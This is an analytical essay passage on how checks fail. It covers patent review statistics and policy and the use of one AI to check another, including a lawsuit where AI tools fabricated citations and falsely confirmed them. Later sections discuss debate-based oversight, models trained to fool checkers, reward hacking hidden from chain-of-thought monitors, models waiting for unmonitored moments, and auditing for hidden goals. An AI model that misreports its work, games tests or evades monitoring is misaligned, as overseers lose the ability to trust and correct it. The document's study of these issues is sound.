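There are good reasons to expect *a* to be above 1, since challengers choose their targets and a company is more willing to fight when it has found a damaging document. But there are also reasons to expect it to be below 1. The owner of a doubtful patent can offer a $200,000 license to a company that would have to pay millions for a trial. The company pays, and no judge reviews the patent. If both sides can tell who would win, they have good reason to settle, which leaves the courts with the close cases. An even split among those cases would be unsurprising whatever the quality of the other patents.

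American courts presume that a patent is valid and require clear and convincing evidence to invalidate it, while a challenger in a review before the board only has to show that invalidity is more likely than not. The same document can therefore be enough for the board to cancel a patent but not for a court to invalidate it.

Review statistics depend just as much on what is counted. The board cancelled about 77% of the patent claims it ruled on between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Mondaq's *IPR and PGR Statistics for Final Written Decisions*. It cancelled every claim it ruled on in 59% of the 118 decisions and none in 18%. *IPR and PGR Statistics for Final Written Decisions Issued in May 2026* (Klodowski, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate of 71%. Yet the USPTO's 2024 study reports that only 10% of patents challenged since 2012 had been completely invalidated.

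These figures are compatible. The office refuses many petitions and the parties settle many others, so the cases that reach a final decision are a selected group. Challengers also tend to attack only the patent claims that threaten them, so a patent can lose every contested claim and keep the rest. People will quote the 77% to make patents look bad or the 10% to defend the office.

*How Many Patents Are Truly Invalid?* (Henkel and Zischka, 2019) tries to estimate how many German patents would fall if someone properly challenged all of them. It concludes that most patents in force would lose at least part of their coverage. Any such estimate has to make assumptions about patents that nobody has contested. The size of the loss can also vary widely. An owner who gives up a broad claim but keeps a narrower one that covers the actual product may have lost little, even though granting the broad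 claim was a mistake.

A deeper objection is that a challenger who searches ten times as long as an examiner will defeat some patents that no affordable examination would have stopped. Legal scholars have defended quick examination by arguing that most patents never matter commercially, so it is cheaper to search lightly at first and search thoroughly only in the few disputes where money is at stake. I find no flaw in this reasoning, but the approach works only if the people in those disputes can get a hearing.

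### The office narrows access to reviews

In March 2025 the USPTO began deciding petitions in two steps. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Director Decides*, the director first considered reasons to refuse a petition other than its merits, such as the patent's age or a trial that would rule on the patent sooner. Judges then assessed the remaining petitions. In October 2025 Director Squires took over the second step as well, partly because of a perception that judges might open reviews to keep themselves in work.

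A patent's age mattered under a doctrine called "settled expectations". Once a patent has been in force for several years, usually six, its owner can expect to keep it, and a challenger needs a good reason for not challenging it sooner.

As a result, the share of petitions that led to a review fell from 68% in fiscal year 2024 to 42% in the part of fiscal year 2026 covered by JD Supra's *2025 Post-Grant Annual Report*. Challengers also filed far fewer petitions at the end of 2025, according to Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups*. The law firm Finnegan reports that the director's first notice of refusals listed 13 case numbers and gave no reasons. Later notices at least sorted the refusals into categories.

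The office also proposed a permanent rule in October 2025. As Crouch (2025), in *All Quiet on the PTAB Front*, explains, it would bar a review in three situations:

- another proceeding has already found the patent claims valid;
- parallel litigation will probably reach a decision on validity first;
- the challenger refuses to give up novelty and obviousness arguments against the patent elsewhere.

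Courts have left the director's discretion in place. A federal appeals court upheld the refusals on November 6, 2025, according to WilmerHale's *PTAB/USPTO Update* (2025). In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Google's case against the settled expectations doctrine, according to *SCOTUS Heeds SG’s Call to Deny Google’s Challenge of PTAB Settled Expectations* (Brachmann, 2026). The doctrine therefore remains in effect, but the Court did not rule that it is lawful.

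The office has since become somewhat less strict. In a May 2026 decision on how the director uses this discretion, Squires stressed correcting examiners' mistakes. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating IPR Discretionary Denial White Waters with Examiner Error* advises challengers that persuasive evidence of a material error can now outweigh settled expectations. Since November 16, 2026, judges have again decided whether petitions are strong enough, under Squires and Duffy's memo *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (2026). The director can still refuse a petition before the judges see it.

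The memo reports that the director refused about 60% of petitions on discretionary grounds in June 2025 but only 15% in September 2026, and attributes the drop to challengers adapting. That may be right, but selection also affects the refusal rate. If 100 challengers apply and the director refuses 60, then 40 go forward. If half of those 100 stop applying because they expect a refusal, and the director refuses 15% of the remaining 50, about 42 go forward. The refusal rate falls by three-quarters, but the number of challengers who go forward barely changes.

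In mid-October 2026, supporters of the proposed rule were urging the government to finish it (McDermott, 2026, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*). Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands* describes dozens of meetings between White House officials and groups on both sides.

### Settled rights and repeated attacks

The office argues mainly that owners need to be able to rely on their patents. Squires told the House subcommittee that some patents had faced up to seven successive petitions, and that there should be a point of "quiet title", after which the matter is closed. Challengers could still join a review that someone else had started, ask the office to reexamine the patent, or go to court.

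C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the rule, says that 54% of petitions are one of several against the same patent. It argues that the cost falls hardest on small companies, for which a patent may be the only thing left to sell if the business fails. The burden is real, but the 54% is a share of petitions, and the share of patents affected is smaller. Of every 100 petitions, 46 are the only one against their patent and the other 54 concern at most 27 patents, so at most 37% of challenged patents face several petitions.

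The office also calculates, in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Recent USPTO Announcements*, that a patent with a 70% chance of surviving one review has less than a 50% chance of surviving two (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). This assumes that the outcomes of the reviews are independent, and whether that is reasonable depends on why patents fail.

Suppose 100 patents are all sound, and judges wrongly cancel 30% of the patents they review. The first review leaves 70 and the second leaves 49, so the office's worry is justified. Now suppose 60 of the patents are sound and 40 are bad, and the judges never cancel a sound patent and catch 75% of the bad ones. The first review again leaves 70, but the second removes 7 or 8 of the 10 remaining bad patents, so about 62 survive. The second review does harm in the first case and good in the second, even though 70% of patents survive the first review in both. To predict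 which will happen, the office would need to know how often its judges cancel sound patents, and it can't work that out from the survival rate.

Repetition also favors whichever side can keep trying. During examination that is the applicant, but after grant it is the challengers, who have to win only one review while the owner has to win them all.

Objectors say that a patent's age is a poor reason to protect it. Representative Darrell Issa, who chaired the hearing and helped to write the law behind these reviews, pointed out that companies often learn of a patent only when its owner sues them. He cited a patent whose owner had asserted it against both the chipmaker Intel and the razor maker Gillette. Few people at either company would have read it beforehand and seen a threat. Such late discovery also weakens the complaint that over 80% of reviews duplicate a court case, since in many of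 them the company requested the review to defend itself after being sued.

A brief by former USPTO director Kathi Vidal for a public interest group goes further. Crouch quotes its argument that the doctrine protects "the very patents most likely to be invalid". The USPTO's study gives some support to the idea that old patents deserve another look. Examiners had reviewed the patents in the study an average of about 12 years before the board's decision, so many would have been past the six-year benchmark when the challenge began. For most of them, examiners used a search system that covered about 50 million documents, half as many as they can search today.

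Other objectors have interests of their own. BSA and its allies represent companies that patent owners often sue, and they stress the cost of defending against lawsuits from investors who buy patents only to enforce them. In the Bloomberg Law opinion piece *Patent Bloat and Agency Laziness Is Making Life More Expensive* (2025), Patrick Leahy, a former senator who led work on the 2011 law, argues more broadly that the office is restricting the correction of its mistakes while pressing examiners to work faster.

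Both sides have a point, because they are arguing about different things. Settled expectations is an argument about fairness to people who have invested in a patent. It is very weak evidence that the patent is valid. To see how weak, let *w* be the chance that a "nothing found" report is wrong and *v* the chance that a wrong one would have drawn a successful challenge by now. If no challenge has succeeded, the chance that it is wrong becomes

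w(1 − v) / (w(1 − v) + 1 − w)

With *w* at one in three and *v* at 2%, years without a challenge reduce the chance that a patent was granted in error only from 33.3% to 32.9%. The absence of a challenge would be much stronger evidence of a correct grant if most wrong grants attracted a capable challenger, but the USPTO says that challengers contest only a very small percentage of patents.

The proposed bar on further challenges to patents that have already survived one has a similar weakness. A court that upholds a patent has found only that the documents it saw were not enough to invalidate it. That verdict doesn't cover a better document that a later challenger might find. The office's own emphasis on examiners' errors suggests that a rule could protect owners from harassment and still make an exception for important new documents.

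### What would make a machine's verdict open to challenge

Publishing a verdict doesn't ensure that the people it affects will hear of it. Every granted patent is public, yet patent lawsuits still surprise companies. If an AI system reports that it found no prior art, or no dangerous flaw in a piece of software, the operator would have to work out whom a mistake would harm and tell them while they can still act.

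Those people also need the search record, so that they can begin where nobody has looked instead of repeating the whole search.

Since November 2025, the USPTO has encouraged challengers to describe how they found their documents. WilmerHale reports that such a description counts in favor of opening a review, particularly if it reveals search methods that the office has neglected. The office also trains examiners on the lessons from reviews. Squires and Duffy report more than 4,200 hours of live training, with 86% of participants saying that it helps them in their daily work. A better test of the training would be whether examiners now find the kinds of documents they used to miss.

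An appeal has to include a new search, but the judge need not do it. In a review, the challenger searches, and the judges only compare the document with the patent claim. If the judge only reread the original report, the appeal would catch errors of reasoning but hardly any missed documents. The judge should also be free to disagree with colleagues. Under the November 2026 memo, a new panel takes over once the first has opened a review, so that no judge has to rule on a case they had already found promising.

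The last requirement is a motive. Where no competitor has enough at stake, an operator could pay a reward for proof that a verdict was wrong. Suppose a thorough search costs $8,000, 9% of "nothing found" reports are wrong, and a searcher catches half of the errors. Searching a random report is then worthwhile only if the reward exceeds 8,000 / (0.09 × 0.5), or about $178,000. If searchers can pick out reports with a one in three chance of being wrong, the threshold falls to $48,000. Rewards would therefore draw searchers to the most doubtful verdicts, where they can correct the most errors, but the operator would still need to check a random sample of the others to learn how many are wrong.

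## Using one AI to check another

In April 2025, an attorney for Magpul Industries, which makes firearm accessories, filed a chart of evidence in a patent lawsuit. One AI system had collected the evidence and a second had checked it. Only two of the 48 citations to the patents' text and history were real.

The attorney, Brian Mitchell, had used a second AI system to check the first, as many people do when they can't afford a thorough human check. A second system costs much less than a challenger's search, and it can be run even when no one has a motive to challenge the patent. The reliability of its approval depends on what information it has access to and whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

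### The second opinion in *In re Mitchell*

Before a patent trial, the court has to decide what disputed words in the patent claims mean, a step called claim construction. Each side proposes definitions and supports them with the intrinsic record, meaning the patent and the letters between the applicant and the patent office. Magpul accused a rival, Mission First Tactical, of infringing its patents on ammunition magazines, and the two companies disputed ten terms.

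According to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*, Mitchell told the judge about uploading the record to an AI system and asking it for supporting citations. Mitchell also asked the system to confirm that the quotations were verbatim and to double-check its work. It reported that it had done both. Mitchell then gave "the results" to a different AI system, which missed the errors and, in Mitchell's words, "compounded the problem". Magpul Industries and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Status Report* (2025) describes the second system's task as cross-checking the citations.

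Neither account mentions giving the second system the patent record. If it had only the chart, it couldn't compare the quotations with their sources. It could only judge whether they sounded right, and they sounded very convincing. For example, Magpul wanted "generally perpendicularly" to be read as allowing for manufacturing tolerances, and the chart quoted a 2014 letter in which the applicant supposedly said almost exactly that.

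Even so, a careful reader could have noticed a problem without opening the patent. Magpul Industries and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Claim Construction Chart* (2025) quotes lines 35–38 of the patent's fifth column in one row and lines 36–39 in another. The two passages should share three lines, but their text is entirely different. The chart also numbers the follower, which pushes cartridges upward, as 60 in some quotations and 16 in another. The second system therefore either missed these contradictions or did not check for them.

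Mission First Tactical's lawyers noticed errors in two of the ten terms. Mitchell then reviewed the whole chart, found that the errors went beyond those two terms, and sent the lawyers a corrected version the next day. Mitchell lost the leading role in the case, but the court imposed no sanctions. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (2026) reports that the USPTO approved a settlement with a public reprimand in July 2026. Mitchell accepted that the conduct broke rules on competence, diligence, misrepresentation and the administration of justice. IP Update's *Hallucinated help* explains that the order attributed the violations to a failure to appreciate AI's limitations and to verify its output, and using a second AI system did not count as verification.

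Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, describes the first tool as drafting the proposed definitions, but according to the status report, the definitions had a basis in the record and the AI had assembled the citations for them. On either account, the errors were easy to check. Looking up all 48 citations at five minutes each would have taken four hours. A report that no prior art exists has no citation to look up, so a second AI system may be the only practical further check.

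### Two checkers, one blind spot

Suppose two AI systems each miss 10% of the flaws in the work they check. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so only 1% of flaws get past both. If they miss the same flaws, the second check adds nothing and 10% still get through.

Most pairs of checkers will be somewhere in between. Let *m* be the share of flaws that each one misses and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The share that both miss is

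m² + ρm(1 − m)

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Flaws that both miss | Second checker's miss rate on flaws the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

A user who knew only that each system catches 90% of flaws could be wrong about the pair by a factor of ten.

Two systems can have correlated errors without any shared training, because some flaws are harder for any system to find. Suppose 90% of flaws are easy and each system misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each system misses 82% of those. Each system then misses 10% of flaws overall. If their errors are otherwise independent, they will both miss 6.8% of all flaws, almost seven times the 1% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. With a third system of the same kind, all three would still miss 5.5%.

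Language models share training text, methods and sometimes parts of their design, much as examiners share habits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

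The correlation was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, which is a good reason to buy the checker from another company. But Kim and colleagues also found higher correlations among the more accurate models, so this precaution may become less effective as models improve. They point out that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others and that better models may be more likely to give them, which could explain part of the pattern.

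Their measure doesn't translate directly into a miss rate for two checkers. It captures whether models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, but two checkers that miss a flaw always give the same wrong answer, that they found nothing. An overseer needs to know how often both checkers are wrong at the same time.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer to this. It takes how often two models agree and removes the agreement one would expect from their accuracy alone:

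similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity is based on how much more often two models agree than they would if their errors were independent. For example, two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and both would be wrong on 1% of the questions. If they actually agree 91% of the time, they have 9 of the 18 possible percentage points of extra agreement, so their similarity is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models give their answers.

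The best second checker may therefore be a weaker one. Suppose a strong model misses 10% of flaws. If a second, equally strong model is added and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5% of flaws. If the second model is instead a mediocre one that misses 30% of flaws, but independently of the first, both will miss only 3%. In this example, a developer who chose the more accurate checker would pick the wrong one. The developer would have to test both candidates on flaws the first model had missed to find the better one.

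### Debate before a weaker judge

A second system may also be a better checker if its job is to win an argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Using one AI to check another suits statements that a single counterexample can refute. Suppose one AI says that no earlier document discloses the first claim of the 2014 clipper application. The judge can't search everything ever published, but the opposing AI can produce the gun patent and point to the trigger, pin and spring. The judge then only has to compare one document with one patent claim, as in an inter partes review.

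Debate can also make a long calculation easier to check. One debater gives the result of a million steps and the intermediate value after step 500,000. The other says which half contains a mistake. They keep halving the disputed part in this way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree over a single step, which the judge can check. In theory, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle far harder problems this way than by reading one side's proof.

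That condition is hard to meet for a "nothing found" report. If the opposing AI misses the gun patent too, it has nothing to show the judge, who is left with a second empty search. Developers might well use two copies of the same model as debaters, and these would have almost identical blind spots. The contest gives the second copy a stronger incentive to search, but it may still search in the same places.

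### A flaw that nobody can locate

Another weakness of debate is that the honest side may know the other is wrong but be unable to find the error. Suppose an inventor claims that a wheel will turn forever and supports this with 200 statements about weights, angles and forces, one of which contains a subtle error. An opponent knows from the conservation of energy that the wheel can't work, but doesn't know which statement is false. If the rules require the opponent to contest one statement and the opponent picks at random, the chance of picking the false one is one in 200.

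Telling the judge that there must be an error somewhere won't help, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. The inventor may not know where the error is either. Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater can turn an easy question into many hard ones and win without having to defend a statement that looks false.

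*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) changes the opponent's task to mitigate this. One AI, the prover, breaks the question into smaller statements. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one statement and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The two AIs repeat this process on that statement until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide.

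The estimator no longer has to find the error. In the example of the wheel, it can give each of the 200 statements a probability of 99.5%, which is correct if it knows that one is false but not which one. A prover can reliably show that one of these numbers is wrong only if it knows where the error is, and doing so exposes the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as a dishonest one needs. The proof assumes stability, which roughly means that a true answer must have an argument that tiny changes in the probabilities wouldn't overturn. Long chains of reasoning often fail this test. If a conclusion requires 200 independent statements to be true and each has a probability of 99.5%, the conclusion has a 37% chance of being true. At 99.9% each, the chance is 82%. Few judges could tell 99.5% from 99.9%, although the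 verdict depends on that difference.

A "nothing found" report can depend on many separate findings all being right. The statement "No document in any of these 200 collections defeats the patent claim" is true only if it is true of every collection, so a small chance of a miss in each one adds up. The mathematical guarantee may therefore be least useful for the searches where people most need help. It should work better for conclusions with several overlapping lines of support, which still hold if one turns out to be somewhat weaker.

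*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* notes that developers who rely on debate to show that a model is safe must also make assumptions about how training turned out and how people will use the system. It also warns that honest debaters can still disclose information they shouldn't through the transcript, even while giving correct and relevant arguments.

### What debate experiments have measured

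Most experiments have tested simpler forms of debate. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models argue over questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which a program had checked against the text. Each question had two possible answers:

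| Judge | Correct without help | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 88% |

These are large improvements, but the evidence was always in the story, and the debaters only had to find it. The debates also had a program that checked the quotations, which Mitchell's second system seems to have lacked. Without that program, a debater could have invented a passage.

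*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the judge couldn't see the text. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as mathematics and logic, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debate consistently beat a single adviser that argued for one answer, which might be wrong.

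*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how often weaker systems could successfully oversee stronger ones. It measured ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. When the stronger system led by 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10.0% of the time when the overseer had to find a back door hidden in code. The back door task is much closer to a search for prior art or security flaws. Both the overseers and the systems they would have to check have improved a great deal since these experiments, but the estimates depend on the gap between them.

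### Training a model to pass the check

In these examples, a checker reviews each system's work after it is produced. In training, developers often use the checker's verdict as a reward, and the model changes in response. This can make the check less informative even if the checker stays the same.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs. Sixty are sound, 30 have flaws that the checker can see and 10 have flaws that it can't. The checker passes 70. Training then rewards the model whenever the checker finds nothing, and the visible flaws disappear. They may have disappeared because the model learned to write sound programs or because it learned to make flaws of the other kind:

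| | Sound | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Pass rate | Flawed programs among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 | 70% | 14% |
| After training, if the model improved | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| After training, if the flaws moved | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 40% |

The developer sees a pass rate of 100% in both cases. The worse outcome can occur even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. On hard problems, a program that only looks right may be easier to write than a correct one, and both earn the same reward.

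The checker caught 30 of the 40 flawed programs before training, so *r* was 75%. After training, it catches none of the flaws that remain. A seeded test built from the old model's flaws would still show a rate of 75%, because the checker would still catch the same ones. The developer would need to build the test from the newly trained model's flaws, which are the ones the checker can't find.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports this kind of drift with human checkers. The researchers trained models to earn human approval on reading questions and programming tasks, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the answers. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on programming. Training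 lowered the reviewers' *r*, although the reviewers were no less careful.

AI checkers can be fooled too. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used one model to read another's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. The monitored model sometimes cheated on programming tasks by getting around the tests, and it often wrote that it planned to. When the researchers penalized the model for such thoughts, it cheated somewhat less at first. With more training, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

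Baker and colleagues recommend leaving the chain of thought out of the reward so that it remains useful for monitoring. That can be hard in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how training exposed the models' chain of thought to grading "quite a lot". This exposure makes an innocent-looking chain of thought weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that the models learned to hide anything.

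Developers can also keep a second checker out of training and use it only for measurement. This works better than using one checker for both, but the separation tends to weaken over time. If developers keep changing the training until the second checker stops finding problems, they have selected a model that passes both checkers. Debate is another remedy. It trains the critic along with the model, so the critic may learn about new kinds of flaws, but it is still rewarded only for flaws it can demonstrate to the judge.

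### Anthropic's "low" risk and METR's review

These problems arise together in Anthropic's reports on the risk from its own models. The company asks whether a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might take actions that contribute to a catastrophe. Like a prior art search, the investigation can find a clear example or fail to find one. Part of the investigation uses AI to check AI. In Anthropic's automated audits, one model tries to provoke bad behavior in another, and a model scores the resulting conversations.

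In the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". They were moderately confident that the models had no consistent dangerous goals. They also thought the models couldn't reliably carry out complicated sabotage without anyone noticing. They didn't consider these two arguments sufficient, so they went through the most plausible routes to a disaster one by one.

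In its August 2026 report, which covers the period up to July 15, Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but added that its evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

The reports also go to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without the passages it planned to withhold from the public. For a March review of the model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), it shared an unredacted report and other material. METR reviewed two successive versions of that report and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

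METR assessed the August report in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section* (October 2026). It tended to agree that the risk was low, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

It may seem odd to agree with a verdict while doubting the methods behind it. The formula for an empty search shows how both can be reasonable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 5% chance before any audit that a model has dangerous goals. Suppose also that the audit finds nothing, and that such a model would have a 1% or a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The remaining risk would be:

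| Chance that the audit detects dangerous goals (*r*) | Model succeeds 1% of the time | Model succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.005% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.9% |

When the model is unlikely to succeed, the risk is small in every row, so a reviewer can accept the verdict without trusting the audit. A more capable model with the same goals and the same clean audit carries 20 times the risk. If the risk was low in July 2026 mainly because the models were unable to cause a catastrophe, reviewers would need new evidence to apply that verdict to a stronger model.

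Anthropic can reasonably reply that it doesn't depend on any single check. A dangerous model would have to behave well in audits, keep its plans out of its chain of thought and avoid the company's monitoring while it acted. These checks are much stronger together than separately if they fail independently. But a model that can recognize when it is being tested might both pass the audits and wait for an unmonitored moment to act. The August report describes a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

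METR saw unredacted versions of the earlier reports, so it could check more of the reasoning than the public could. Still, an outside reviewer who works from a company's own evidence is unlikely to notice bad behavior that none of the company's tests revealed, just as a judge who only rereads a search report is unlikely to notice prior art the search missed.

Anthropic has tried to measure how well auditors detect a problem that is known to exist. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. One model and four teams is a very small sample, and a planted goal may be easier to find than one that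 arose by accident. Still, the result suggests that *r* depends heavily on what the auditors can access.
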